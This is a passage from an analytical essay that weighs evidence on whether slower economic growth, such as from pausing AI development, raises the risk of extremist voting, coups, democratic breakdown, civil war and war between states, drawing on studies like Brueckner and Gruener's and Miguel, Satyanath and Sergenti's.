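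Doerr, Gissler and colleagues, in *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization*, isolate one economic cause of the Nazi vote. Danatbank, Germany's second-largest bank, failed in July 1931 after a large textile company defaulted on its loans. Cities whose firms depended on Danatbank had shown no extra support for the Nazis in any earlier national election. During the crisis, incomes across German cities fell by 14 percent on average, and by about 8 percentage points more in the cities exposed to Danatbank. Between September 1930 and July 1932, this exposure raised the Nazi vote by up to 2.9 percentage points, or 15 percent of the party's average gain.

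The failure of another big lender, Dresdner Bank, did similar economic damage to the cities that relied on it, but the Nazi vote did not surge there in the same way. Doerr and colleagues attribute the difference to propaganda. The press had made Danatbank and its Jewish manager, Jakob Goldschmidt, the public face of the crisis, and the Nazis presented the crash as proof that Jews controlled finance. In towns with a long history of antisemitism, Danatbank's presence added 6 points to the party's gains. Lost income therefore seems to have radicalised voters mainly where a party blamed a group that they were already inclined to blame.

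### When growth is merely slow

We can learn little from Weimar Germany about a country where incomes keep rising. The closest test of that situation is *Growth and Extremism* (Brueckner and Gruener, 2016), which used surveys from 16 European countries between 1970 and 2002. The surveys asked people twice a year how they would vote if there were an election the next day. The paper compared each country with itself over time and controlled for changes that affected all of Europe at once.

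When growth over the previous half-year was 1 percentage point lower, support for extreme right-wing parties was about 0.14 points higher. The effect was about the same whether the economy was shrinking or just growing slowly, and it still appeared with growth averaged over five years. So slower growth seems to help the extreme right a little even when the economy is still growing. A country's level of income made no difference, and growth had no consistent effect on support for the far left.

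To check that growth was the cause, Brueckner and Gruener used changes in the world oil price, which hurt growth most in countries that import a lot of oil. The resulting estimates were somewhat larger than the first ones but statistically compatible with them. When they split the countries by inequality, one estimate for the more equal half came close to a point of extra support for each point of lost growth. In the less equal half, most estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The United States is less equal than most of Western Europe, so on this evidence slower growth might add little to support for its far right.

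A gain of 0.14 points was almost a tenth of the extreme right's support at the time, which averaged 1.6 percent. If growth affects far-right parties in proportion to their size, a party with 20 percent of the vote today would gain nearly 2 points for each point of lost growth. Parties that large were rare in these countries before 2002, so the study can't show whether the effect is proportional.

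Brueckner and Gruener also ask why a voter who is disappointed with the government would choose extremists over the moderate opposition. They argue that growth makes an extremist government riskier for the voter. Suppose a voter earns 100 now. An extreme party offers 110, taking the extra 10 from some minority, but there is an 18 percent chance that it will later take everything from the voter's own group. If incomes don't grow, the voter expects 110 now and 90.2 later from the extremists, a total of 200.2, compared with 200 from the moderates. If incomes will grow by half before the later period, the voter expects 245.3 from the extremists and 250 from the moderates, so the moderates are the better choice.

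The full model also includes people's dislike of risk, which this example leaves out. It would explain why slow growth does not help the far left, since everyone knows that the far left will take from the rich. The results fit this theory, though Brueckner and Gruener also present them in their VoxEU column as support for Friedman's view of growth and democracy.

An earlier version of the study, *Economic growth and the rise of political extremism* (2010), concluded that extremists were unlikely to win majorities in rich countries unless growth fell extremely sharply. They can still gain power without a majority, by joining a coalition or pushing larger parties to adopt their policies.

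### How much of the populist vote economics explains

A factor can decide an election without explaining most of the votes. In *Economic causes of populism*, Margalit gives the example of Brexit, which won by less than four points. Economic insecurity from globalisation may have moved enough people to change the result, but it would still not explain why most of the 52 percent voted to leave. Margalit makes the same point about Donald Trump's victory in 2016. By one estimate, if the surge in Chinese imports had been half as large, the margins in Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan would have changed by only about 2 points each, but Trump would have lost all three states.

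These examples weaken the stagnation argument less than they might seem to, because someone who worries about a slowdown cares whether it would put extremists in power, and a small effect can do that in a close election. But an import surge differs from slow growth. The American economy as a whole grew while Chinese competition was closing factories, so the import surge is evidence about who loses from economic change.

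Margalit thinks the main causes of populism are cultural. Western countries have become more diverse, more urban and better educated, and many older and more conservative people feel they have lost standing. Research also finds that voters' worries about immigration have little to do with their own finances. On this view, the financial crisis triggered the populist wave but was not its root cause. Margalit concedes that cultural explanations are harder to measure.

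Culture and economics are also hard to separate. *Economic Insecurity and the Demand of Populism in Europe* (Guiso, Herrera and colleagues, 2023) finds that economic insecurity increases the populist vote partly by changing people's trust and attitudes. A study that treats those attitudes as a rival explanation will therefore attribute some of the economy's effect to culture. But *Economic Insecurity and the Causes of Populism, Reconsidered* (Margalit, 2019) argues that disliking social change also makes people gloomier about the economy.

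Weak economies and populism are correlated partly because populists weaken economies. In *Populist Leaders and the Economy* (2023), Funke, Schularick and Trebesch studied 51 populist presidents and prime ministers since 1900, comparing each country with a combination of similar countries that had no populist leader. Fifteen years after a populist took office, income per person was about 10 percent lower than in the comparison group. If slow growth did bring a populist to power, the economic cost could therefore be about twice the 4.9 percent loss from a two-year delay to AI that would have raised growth to 4.5 percent.

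### Coups

Slow growth is more clearly linked to coups than to extremist votes, but coups happen mostly in poor countries. In *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*, Londregan and Poole (1990) analysed 121 countries from 1950 to 1982. They found that both low income and slow growth made a coup more likely, and that coups were about 21 times as likely in the poorest countries as in the richest. The "coup trap" in the title refers to the way one coup makes another more likely.

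They found no sign that coups reduced growth in turn. *Political Instability and Economic Growth* (Alesina, Özler and colleagues, 1996) covered a wider set of government collapses in 113 countries over the same years, and found that growth was lower when a government was likely to fall.

Later tests mostly support the link between growth and coups. *When to Expect a Coup d'État?* (Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt, 2016) tested 66 previously proposed causes in a very large number of combinations. Slow growth was one of the few that remained linked to coups, along with earlier coups and other political violence. *Revisiting Economic Shocks and Coups* (Kim, 2016) used rainfall and temperature as a natural experiment and found that weather that hurt the economy made coup attempts more likely. As with other weather studies, the result applies best to countries where many people farm.

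Rich countries have had too few coup attempts for anyone to measure how growth affects their likelihood. One recent illegal attempt to seize power, President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law in South Korea in December 2024, had no obvious connection with stagnation. The economy was growing by about 2 percent a year, and Yoon's quarrel was with a parliament that the opposition controlled. Parliament voted within hours to end martial law.

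### The survival of democracies

High income protects a democracy much more clearly than economic growth does. The classic evidence comes from *What Makes Democracies Endure?* (1996), in which the political scientist Adam Przeworski and three co-authors followed 135 countries from 1950 to 1990. They calculated democracy's hazard rate at different incomes, which is the chance that a democracy that had survived until a given year would end in that year. The incomes are in 1985 dollars, each worth about three of today's.

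| Income per person | Chance of breakdown per year | Expected life of a democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | 12% | 8 years |
| $1,000–2,000 | 6% | 17 years |
| $2,000–4,000 | 3% | 33 years |
| $4,000–6,000 | 1% | 100 years |

No democracy in their data fell at an income above $6,055 (roughly $18,000 today), the level Argentina had reached before its coup in 1976.

Slower growth does not take away the income a country already has. If wealth is what protects democracy, a country with an average income of $50,000 would stay protected through thirty years of no growth. The stagnation argument therefore depends on growth itself protecting democracy, separately from wealth, even in countries that are already rich.

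Svolik (2008), in *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation*, looked for such an effect by separating secure democracies from those that have survived so far only by luck. Economic development affects whether a democracy becomes secure, and recessions raise the risk of collapse among democracies that are not. This suggests that recessions endanger only fragile democracies, though nobody can directly observe whether a particular democracy is fragile.

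Some countries that looked fairly safe in 1990 have since proved fragile. Elected leaders weakened democracy from within in Turkey and Hungary, both well above the poorest income groups. Viktor Orbán won power in Hungary in 2010, after a severe financial crisis. Gyöngyösi and Verner, cited by Doerr and colleagues, found that the currency crisis there also increased votes for a different party, on the far right, that promised relief to people with mortgages. Again, though, this was a crisis and not just slow growth.

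The level of income could matter more for poor countries. The estimates here assume that the rates in the table apply and that no democracy falls above $6,000. A democracy with an income of $2,000 in 1985 dollars that grows by 2 percent a year needs 35 years to reach $4,000, and its chance of surviving that long is about 34 percent. If AI raises growth to 4.5 percent, that chance rises to about 56 percent because the country leaves the dangerous range much sooner. A two-year delay in the faster growth lowers it to just under 55 percent. A permanent ban could therefore do serious harm to fragile democracies, while a short pause would do very little harm.

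That calculation assumes that AI would speed up growth in poor countries and that higher income causes democracies to survive. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008) question the second assumption in *Income and Democracy*. When they compared each country only with itself over time, the link between income and democracy disappeared. Something in a country's history, such as the institutions it inherited, may have made it both rich and democratic.

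### Japan, Italy and Britain

Japan is the hardest case for the argument that stagnation leads to extremist voting. After its property and stock-market bubble burst around 1990, income per person grew by a little under 1 percent a year for three decades, and a banking crisis hit in the late 1990s. For most of that time Japan had no strong national populist party. Voters did punish the government. Funke and colleagues count six new parties that entered parliament between 1990 and 2000, and one of them, the Democratic Party of Japan, won a landslide in 2009 against the Liberal Democrats, who had ruled almost without interruption since 1955. The Democrats were moderates, and Brueckner and Gruener thought disappointed voters would more naturally turn to a moderate opposition than to extremists.

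One could reply that Japan did not really stagnate. Fernández-Villaverde, Ventura and Yao (2023) point out in *The Wealth of Working Nations* that Japan's output per working-age adult grew by 31.9 percent between 1998 and 2019, slightly more than the 29.5 percent in the United States. Growth per person looked poor mainly because the population was ageing. Unemployment also stayed low, peaking at about 5.5 percent. But average pay hardly rose after inflation, so many Japanese workers did experience something close to stagnation.

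Japan's long political calm seemed to end in July 2025, when Sanseito, a nationalist party with the slogan "Japanese First", won 14 seats in the upper house and about an eighth of the proportional vote, and the governing coalition lost its majority there. Slow growth does not explain the timing well, since it had already lasted more than thirty years. More recently, workers had been getting poorer because prices rose faster than pay in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and the number of foreign residents had reached a record.

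In the next election, in February 2026, the Liberal Democrats won more than two-thirds of the seats in the lower house under their new leader, Sanae Takaichi, while Sanseito won only a few. Takaichi is a nationalist who takes a hard line on immigration, so some former Sanseito voters may have found what they wanted in the governing party.

Italy fits the stagnation argument better. Its income per person was about the same in 2019 as in 2000, and populists have done very well there. The Five Star Movement won 25.5 percent of the vote in its first national election in 2013 and entered government in 2018. Giorgia Meloni, whose party has its roots in the postwar far right, became prime minister in 2022. Stagnation may have helped these later populists, but it did not create the opening for them. Italy's old party system collapsed in a corruption scandal between 1992 and 1994, before the long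 stagnation began. The Northern League, a right-wing populist party, had already grown from 1.3 percent of the vote in 1987 to 8.7 percent in 1992.

Britain's growth was healthy until the financial crisis of 2008 and has been poor since. The country voted for Brexit in 2016, and Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, won 14 percent of the vote in the 2024 general election and came first in England's local elections in May 2025. This sequence is equally consistent with stagnation causing the political damage and with the financial crisis causing it. However, the effects of financial crises that Funke and colleagues measured had mostly faded after ten years, and Reform's rise came more than ten years after the 2008 crisis.

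Immigration explains the contrast between these countries at least as well as growth does. Foreign citizens are about 3 percent of Japan's population and about 9 percent of Italy's, and roughly one in six people in Britain was born abroad. The countries also have different voting systems, parties and histories, and three cases are too few to show how much each difference contributed.

Japan has grown slowly for a generation without a strong populist party, so slow growth is not enough to produce one. Growth is not enough to prevent one either. Poland's income per person more than doubled between 1990 and 2015, and its economy kept growing through the financial crisis, yet the populist Law and Justice party won power in 2015.

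### What an AI slowdown would resemble

Most of the evidence that bad economies destabilise politics is about sudden crises or falling incomes. Brueckner and Gruener provide the main evidence that slow growth has an effect while incomes are still rising. The table uses their results and those of Funke and colleagues to estimate how the vote share of a far-right party that starts with 10 percent would change. Where the table gives a range for slower growth, the low figure is based on treating the 0.14 points as the direct effect of one point of annual growth, and the high figure is based on the assumption that the effect is proportional to the party's size.

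| What happens to the economy | Source | Change in the party's vote |
|---|---|---|
| Recession with a financial crisis | Funke and colleagues | +3 to 4 points |
| Ordinary recession | Funke and colleagues | +0.8 points |
| Growth falls from 2% to zero | Brueckner and Gruener | +0.3 to 1.8 points |
| Growth falls from 4.5% to 2% | Brueckner and Gruener | +0.4 to 2.2 points |
| Growth stays at 2% and never reaches 4.5% | Brueckner and Gruener | no change |

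Pacing or a short training pause that began today would be closest to the last row. The country might miss a fall in extremist support of 0.4 to 2.2 points from faster growth. The same policy would be riskier after AI had already raised growth to 4.5 percent, though the effect on extremist support should be temporary. In Brueckner and Gruener's data, about 70 percent of any change in far-right support carried over from one half-year to the next, so about half would disappear within a year of growth recovering.

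A country that slowed down alone might do worse than these figures suggest. In the European Union, Eurosceptic parties tend to be stronger in regions that have fallen behind the rest of their country and grown more slowly than they once did, including some that are still fairly rich. Voters might react similarly if their whole country fell behind its rivals.

If growth without AI turned out to be close to zero, a ban lasting decades would be more like what happened in Japan or Italy. A pause would have the largest effect in the table only if it set off a financial crisis. A government could reduce that danger by announcing the limits early and tightening them gradually.

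## Slow growth and armed conflict

The fourth premise of the stagnation argument is that low growth makes war more likely. Falling incomes probably help cause civil wars in poor countries, but the few tests on wars between states suggest that these wars are more common after good economic times than after bad ones. Very little of this research measures zero-sum thinking. Economists mostly explain civil war by what people can earn from fighting, so even their best results do not show that resentment connects low growth to war.

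### Jobs, loot and the value of the state

Civil wars happen mostly in poor countries. Miguel (2011), in *Economic Shocks, Weather, and Civil War*, reports that countries near the bottom of the world's income distribution have several times as many civil wars as countries in the top quarter. But some of that gap exists because wars make countries poor.

A fall in income can cause a war by making fighters cheaper to recruit. A farmhand who earns $60 a month has no financial reason to join a militia that offers $50. If his wage drops to $40, the militia pays better, and he may join if he is willing to take the risk. Economists use the term "opportunity cost of fighting" for the income he gives up by joining.

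Wealth can also cause war by making control of the state more valuable. If the world oil price doubles, an oil exporter's government has far more money for rebels to seize. Oil wells employ few people, so the boom does little to raise a farmhand's wage, and he has more reason to fight. Bazzi (2014), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Conflict*, adds that higher prices can give the government more money to suppress its opponents, and give rebels who profit from the boom more money to keep fighting.

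A rise in national income can therefore make civil war more or less likely, depending on who gets the money. Bazzi describes research by Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas, who found both effects in Colombia: violence increased in oil-producing districts when oil prices rose and in coffee-growing districts when coffee prices fell.

### Rainfall and civil conflict in Africa

The best-known evidence that lower growth causes civil conflict comes from *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti, 2004), which covers 41 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from 1981 to 1999. Most of these economies relied on rain-fed farming, so changes in rainfall served as a natural experiment. When a country's rainfall dropped by 20 percent from one year to the next, its economic growth was about 1 percentage point lower.

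The study counted a civil conflict in any year when fighting between a government and an organised opponent killed at least 25 people. The average country was in conflict 27 percent of the time. When growth was 5 percentage points lower, the chance of conflict the following year was almost 13 percentage points higher, an increase of nearly half. For wars that killed at least 1,000 people a year, the proportional increase was similar, but the estimate was less certain.

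Sierra Leone fits this account. Rainfall there dropped 10 percent in 1990, and rebels began a civil war in 1991 with help from Liberian troops. The war might have died down when those troops left in 1993, but rainfall was poor for the next five years and the rebels recruited plenty of young villagers, many of whom joined for the chance to loot.

Miguel and colleagues found the large effect only when they used rainfall to isolate changes in growth. When they compared growth and conflict directly, the link was weak and not statistically significant. They suspect that poor income statistics hid the true relationship, but acknowledge that some of their results fit this explanation badly. They also found no sign that slow growth was less dangerous in richer or more democratic African countries.

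### The dispute over rainfall

Ciccone (2011) objected that a drop in rainfall is not always a drought. Suppose a region that normally gets 1,000 millimetres of rain a year gets 1,250 one year and 1,000 the next. Rainfall has fallen by 20 percent, but the harvest should be normal. Miguel and colleagues' measure counts this the same as a fall from 1,000 millimetres to 800, which would be a drought.

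Ciccone therefore looked at how much rain fell each year. In the original data, new conflicts were not significantly more likely after a dry year. They were more likely two years after an unusually wet one, which is hard to explain if failed harvests cause wars. In newer data through 2009, Ciccone found no robust link between rain and conflict with either measure.

Miguel and Satyanath (2011), in *Re-examining Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, replied that their main result holds under the changed measure. When they used yearly rainfall levels to predict growth, each lost point of growth raised the chance of conflict by 1.9 points, compared with about 2.6 originally, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also defended their first method, arguing that people often react strongly to losing something they recently had, so a normal harvest might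 upset a farmer who had just had a very good one.

Ciccone (2011) disputes this in *Estimating the Effect of Transitory Economic Shocks on Civil Conflict*, pointing out that a country already at war is much more likely to be at war the next year. After allowing for this, he found that conflict in the original data was less likely two years after low rainfall. He accepts a narrower claim, that conflict was more likely when a dry year followed a wet one. Farmers in those dry years lost income they used to have, whereas people who miss out on growth from AI would not, so even if the pattern shows that disappointed hopes lead to violence, it may not apply to slower AI development.

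Rainfall data cannot settle whether income affects conflict in more recent years. Miguel and Satyanath found that the link between rainfall and African economic growth was no longer statistically significant after 1999, perhaps because so much of the growth since then has come from outside farming. They argue that Ciccone's newer data are therefore a poor test of the question. The updated rainfall and conflict data also differ noticeably from those used in 2004, so the same method can give different results for the same years.

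The "one half" figure is thus much less reliable than its fame suggests. Miguel and Satyanath put more trust in local studies, several of which do find that economic setbacks lead to violence, with increases in land invasions in Brazil, rebel recruitment in Burundi and Hindu-Muslim riots in India.

### What commodity prices add

Changes in world commodity prices are another natural experiment. A small country that exports coffee has almost no influence over the price of coffee. Price changes also usually last much longer than the effects of a dry year, so they are better evidence of what happens when people lose income permanently.

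*Economic Shocks and Conflict* (Bazzi and Blattman, 2014) found that changes in export prices had no effect on whether new conflicts began, even when the changes were large and the countries were already at high risk. Rising prices did seem to make existing wars somewhat shorter and less deadly. The data covered 65 commodities and 118 low- and middle-income countries between 1957 and 2007. An earlier version of the paper (Bazzi and Blattman, 2011) argued that errors and publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour striking results, had probably distorted research on the subject.

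*Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, 2020) draws on a search of more than 3,300 studies, which found 46 natural experiments. There was enough information to combine the results of 37. On average, a rise in commodity prices made no difference to conflict, but this average combined effects in opposite directions. The table shows the estimates. A figure of −0.02 means that when prices rise by one standard deviation (a typical-sized change), conflict falls by 0.02 standard deviations.

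| Commodity | Average across the studies | Allowing for real differences between studies |
|---|---|---|
| Farm products | −0.021 | −0.009 |
| Oil and gas | +0.010 | +0.010 |
| Minerals dug by hand, such as some diamonds and gold | +0.004 | +0.004 |
| Minerals from commercial mines | 0.000 | +0.003 |
| All commodities | −0.001 | +0.004 |

We would expect this pattern if both wages and loot matter. Farming employs many people, so higher crop prices give them a reason not to fight. Oil employs few people and makes a government worth overthrowing. Rebels can easily steal and carry diamonds. The exceptions among crops also fit the theory. In one study, higher banana prices increased conflict only where large plantations grew the fruit, since plantations need fewer workers.

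The effects can be large where many people depend on one crop, even though they look tiny in the table. Blair and colleagues calculate that when coffee prices rose by 190 percent between 1993 and 1998, attacks in coffee-growing areas of Peru and Colombia fell by 55 percent. The result for farm products is less certain than that example suggests, because it is statistically strong as a summary of the existing studies but not once the calculation allows for how much the true effect may vary from place to place.

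Statistics on civil war leave out some of the violence that follows a loss of income. The price of maize in Mexico fell by 59 percent between 1990 and 2005. In research that Bazzi describes, areas suited to maize then had lower rural wages, more marijuana and opium poppy cultivation, and more killings by drug cartels.

### Ciccone's return to the question

Ciccone, who had criticised the rainfall result, has since found evidence that lost income does cause civil wars. *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War* (Ciccone 2025) uses Bazzi and Blattman's data but measures prices differently. Researchers usually combine the prices of a country's exports into an index that gives more weight to its bigger exports. Bazzi and Blattman updated these weights as exports changed, while Ciccone keeps them fixed.

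Suppose the price of coffee has quadrupled since some starting year, the price of cotton hasn't changed, and each makes up half of a country's exports. The index is 4<sup>0.5</sup> × 1<sup>0.5</sup>, or 2. If unrest then disrupts the coffee harvest and coffee's share of exports drops to a quarter, the updated index falls to 4<sup>0.25</sup>, or about 1.4, even if both prices stay the same. Updating the weights can therefore make the early signs of a war look like a fall in prices, or hide the effect of a real fall.

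With fixed weights, a typical rise in farm prices over three years reduces the yearly chance of a civil war starting by 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points, or about 30 percent. The estimated effect is much smaller and not statistically significant with changing weights. Bazzi reported in 2014 that fixing the weights made no important difference to his results. The two analyses differ in other ways, including whether they adjust for how much a country's economy depends on exports, so the dispute may continue. But Ciccone gives a good reason to prefer fixed weights, and the result agrees with most of the local evidence on crops.

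The greatest danger of civil war from an AI slowdown could therefore be far from the countries that slow down. Suppose a badly managed pause caused a global slump that lowered Ciccone's farm price index by 10 percent in all 118 countries. If his estimate applies equally to falling prices, the annual chance that a civil war begins would rise by about 0.3 percentage points in each country for three years, or roughly one extra civil war in total.

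This would be a terrible harm, but it depends on a slump that most proposed slowdowns would not cause. A short delay that only slowed growth in rich countries would affect world farm prices much less than a slump would. A slump would probably also lower the price of oil, which, according to evidence collected by Blair and colleagues, would make conflict less likely in oil-producing countries.

### Applying the African estimate to a rich country

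In Miguel and colleagues' main estimate for Africa, each percentage point of lost growth raises the chance of civil conflict by 2.55 percentage points. This estimate may not hold for a country like the United States. If it did, a policy that reduced growth from 2.5 percent to 2 percent would raise the chance of conflict there by about 1.3 percentage points.

The African result, a rise of 1.3 percentage points in the chance of conflict from a starting level of 27 percent, can be applied to a rich country in two ways. Suppose the rich country's yearly chance of civil conflict starts at 0.1 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration. Adding 1.3 points would make conflict about fourteen times as likely. Applying the same proportional increase, about 5 percent, would raise the risk only to 0.105 percent. The first increase is about 270 times as large as the second, and we can't determine from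 the African data which estimate is better, because no country in them had a risk as low as 0.1 percent for reasons such as a strong state and a rich population.

Even the 2.55 estimate is very uncertain. Its margin of error runs from about 0.4 to 4.7, so the rise for half a point of lost growth could be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.4 points. Rainfall also predicts African growth only weakly. It scored 4.5 on a standard test of how well an instrument predicts, and statisticians often want at least 10, so the true margin of error could be wider. If Ciccone is right about how to measure drought, the effect may not exist.

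The method does not work in rich countries either. Miguel and colleagues found no robust link between rainfall and growth in industrialised countries and said that their approach was inappropriate outside Africa. They found that growth mattered equally for conflict in richer and poorer African countries, but warned that most of these countries were poor and undemocratic, with similar colonial histories, so the comparison is weak evidence about a country like Canada.

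A slowdown would also affect incomes differently from rainfall. According to Ciccone, the effect of rainfall on African incomes disappears within about two years. The income lost to a delay in AI never fully comes back, so the African estimate could be too low. It could also be too high, because average incomes in the African sample were shrinking by about half a percent a year, and a bad year usually meant hardship. In the rich country, incomes would still be growing by 2 percent. Miguel and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of good and bad years, but few of their countries had experienced the steady growth typical of rich countries.

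The most important objection is that the mechanism would be missing in rich countries. In Africa, bad harvests seem to have driven poor young men to join militias that were already recruiting, in countries where the government was too weak to stop them. For someone earning $50,000 in a rich country, half a percentage point of growth is worth $250 a year. It is hard to imagine anyone taking up arms over that amount, and few rich countries have a rebel army to join.

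Rich countries have had too few civil conflicts to estimate the effect of slow growth directly. One of the deadliest was the Troubles in Northern Ireland, which killed 3,532 people between the late 1960s and 1998, according to Lehmann's *The Paradoxes of War*. The conflict began as a dispute about civil rights and national identity while British living standards were rising. It shows that a rich country can have a long civil conflict without economic stagnation first, though one case cannot show that growth makes no difference.

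### Do leaders start wars to distract from hard times?

People who fear that stagnation will lead to war between states often assume that slow growth makes voters or rivals restless, and that unpopular leaders then pick fights abroad to unite the public behind them. Political scientists call this diversionary war. The usual example is Argentina, whose military rulers invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 during a deep recession.

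The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey rejects this theory in *The Causes of War*, first published in 1973. According to Lehmann's review of the 2025 edition, Blainey examined several supposed cases from the past three centuries and found that the evidence did not support them. One was the claim that a Russian minister wanted "a little victorious war" against Japan in 1904 to prevent a revolution. Blainey also argues that a divided country is poorly placed to start a war because fighting may deepen its divisions, and that leaders know this.

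Blainey thinks that wars begin when leaders on both sides are too confident of winning. Prosperity increases this confidence. A Hoover Institution article on Blainey's book lists the seven things he says leaders consider when they judge their strength, including whether their economy could sustain the war they have in mind. The First World War began at the peak of a boom in world exports. Isegoria's *War*, a blog post about the book, quotes Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, Germany's chancellor in 1914, as saying that Germans had "developed so amazingly in the last twenty years" that many overestimated their strength.

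The available statistical tests favour Blainey. In *Economic Growth and Violent International Conflict*, Boehmer (2010) used a worldwide sample of states from 1875 to 1999 and found that states whose economies had been growing were more likely to get into violent conflicts with other states. He found no support for the idea that economic slowdowns lead to such conflicts. His explanation is that several years of growth make leaders more willing to answer threats and escalate disputes. Growth in military spending did not have the same effect in his data, which counts against the alternative explanation that governments preparing for war raise GDP by spending heavily on weapons.

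*Economic Growth's Catalyzing Effect on War* (Boehmer and Sacko, 2023) also argues that growth can make war more likely, because long expansions make leaders and the public optimistic about using force. Democracy and trade reduced the risk of war in the paper's results, so growth was most dangerous where these restraints were weak.

These results don't establish that slower growth makes war between states less likely. If it does, the fourth premise is backwards for this kind of war. But neither study relies on a natural experiment, and something else, such as a government's ambition, could produce both growth and aggression. Much of the data also comes from before nuclear weapons, which made war between great powers far more dangerous for whoever started it.

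The tests could also miss the most important case on the other side. The Great Depression helped the Nazis take power, and Hitler started a world war in 1939. But the German economy had been growing quickly for six years by then, so a test that compares wars with recent growth would count the Second World War as a war that followed good times, even though it might not have happened without the earlier slump. The Depression mattered because it helped to change who governed Germany, and diversion had little to do with it. A slowdown in AI would be dangerous in the same way only if it brought similarly aggressive leaders to power.

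The risk of armed conflict seems to depend on a country's income level as well as its growth. *Violent Adolescence* (2005) finds that countries at a middle level of development are the most likely to enter armed disputes with other states. Very poor countries lack the means to pursue claims on their neighbours' territory, and rich ones have less to gain from territory because they depend more on services and trade than on land. Slower growth would leave a rich country's income at a safe level. It would keep some middle-income countries in the dangerous range for longer but also delay poorer countries from reaching it, so its overall effect is unclear.

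### Trade and the fear of being cut off

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that leaders care more about how much they expect to trade in future than about how much they trade today. A country that depends on imports has a good reason to keep the peace if it expects them to continue, but a reason to fight before it grows weaker if it expects to lose them. The standard example is Japan, which relied on the United States for most of its oil and attacked Pearl Harbor a few months after Washington cut off the supply in 1941.

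Good evidence supports the peaceful half of this argument. *How the Wealth of Nations Conditions the Liberal Peace* (Mousseau, Hegre and Oneal, 2003) studied fatal disputes between states from 1885 to 1992 and found that countries were less likely to fight when trade between them was important to their economies. But trade was also booming in 1914, so trade alone is not enough to prevent a war. Copeland explains this by arguing that German leaders feared losing future access to markets and raw materials, though historians disagree about how much that fear mattered.

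If Copeland is right, how a government slows AI could matter more than how much growth it gives up. When a country's own companies pace their development, this doesn't affect trade. But if a group of countries enforced a ban by denying chips to everybody else, those outside the group would learn that they may lose access to an important technology. They might see this as a threat even if it barely affected their current growth. Supporters of such a ban could reduce the danger by offering a secure supply of chips and existing AI services to any country that joins.

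### When one country overtakes another

In 1958 the political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed that major wars are most likely when a rising power catches up with the leading one. The rising power wants more influence, and the leader may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage. Graham Allison popularized the idea in *Destined for War* (2017), which lists sixteen cases in the past five hundred years of a rising power threatening to displace a ruling one, twelve of which ended in war. Critics dispute his choice of cases, and sixteen is too few for reliable statistics. In this theory, the risk depends on how fast a country grows relative to its rival, so if slower AI development reduced both countries' growth equally, it would not bring the rising power any closer to catching up.

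Suppose country A's economy is 50 percent larger than country B's, and AI would let both grow by 4.5 percent a year. If A gives up AI permanently and grows by 2 percent a year while B continues with AI, B catches up in about 17 years. If growth with AI is 12 percent instead, B catches up in about 4 years. A two-year delay has a much smaller effect, reducing A's lead from 50 percent to 43 percent in the 4.5 percent case and to 24 percent in the 12 percent case. If both countries slow down by the same amount, A keeps its whole lead.

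Economic size is only a rough measure of power, and the balance in AI could change much sooner than the economic balance. If a country paused alone and its rival used the time to develop far better cyberweapons or military planning, the rival could gain a decisive advantage long before its economy was larger. The country that had paused might be tempted to attack the rival's data centres to prevent this. This danger comes from the military uses of AI and would exist even if the pause did not slow growth.

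Blainey's theory that wars start when both sides expect to win also suggests that a one-sided slowdown is more dangerous than a joint one. If only one country paused, both would struggle to judge how much the pause had changed their relative strength. The country that kept going might become overconfident because its economy was booming, while the one that paused might still trust in its larger army. A joint slowdown would give both a clearer idea of their relative strength, provided each could check that the other was complying.

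The exception is diversionary war, since a joint slowdown would give leaders in two countries, rather than one, a weaker economy to distract people from. But that theory has the least statistical support. A joint slowdown could also change the balance of power if one country's economy depended more on AI than the other's, or if a third country ignored the agreement and caught up with both. Even so, most of these theories imply that slowing down together is safer than slowing down alone, so the risk of war between states is a better argument for an international agreement than for letting AI develop at full speed.

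## Whether growth from AI would calm politics

The fifth premise of the stagnation argument assumes that growth from AI would steady societies. It might not, even if growth has done so in the past. To have that effect, the growth would probably have to be broad-based, meaning that it raises the incomes of most households and not only average income.

### How the average can rise while most people lose

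Suppose AI makes a country of five households richer, but most of them don't share in the gain. The table compares this with slower growth that everyone shares. All figures are adjusted for inflation.

| Household | Income now | 5% growth, unevenly shared | 2% growth, evenly shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | $20,000 | $19,000 | $20,400 |
| Second | $35,000 | $34,000 | $35,700 |
| Middle | $50,000 | $48,000 | $51,000 |
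| Fourth | $70,000 | $70,000 | $71,400 |
| Richest | $125,000 | $144,000 | $127,500 |
| Average | $60,000 | $63,000 | $61,200 |

With 5 percent growth, average income rises by $3,000, but the middle household's income falls by 4 percent. Friedman thinks growth makes people more tolerant because they see that their lives are better than before. Here only the richest household is better off, and three of the five are poorer. By his reasoning, the country would be more tolerant with 2 percent growth. Brueckner and Gruener's European results are consistent with this, since faster growth reduced support for the extreme right mainly in the more equal countries.

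The weak-links model shows how AI could divide people in this way. In the earlier example, machines raise the amount of easily automated work, E, from 2 to 20 while hard work, H, stays at 2, so output rises from 1 to 1.82. In a competitive market, pay for a unit of work roughly matches what one more unit would add to output, which here is (output/E)² for easy work and (output/H)² for hard work. Both start at 0.25. After automation, pay for hard work more than triples to 0.83, while pay for easy work falls by 97 percent to 0.008. Real losses would be smaller because people would move into better-paid work, but retraining takes time, and a 55-year-old accountant may never become a nurse.

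### The case that rapid growth destabilises

In the early 1960s, American officials hoped that economic development would protect poor countries from communism. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *Rapid Economic Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (1963) that fast growth could do the opposite. The American Interest's *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (2006) describes his reasons for thinking that many people get poorer while an economy grows quickly. The country has to consume less to invest more. The winners may gain more than the losers lose, so average income rises while the median falls. Prices may also rise faster than wages.

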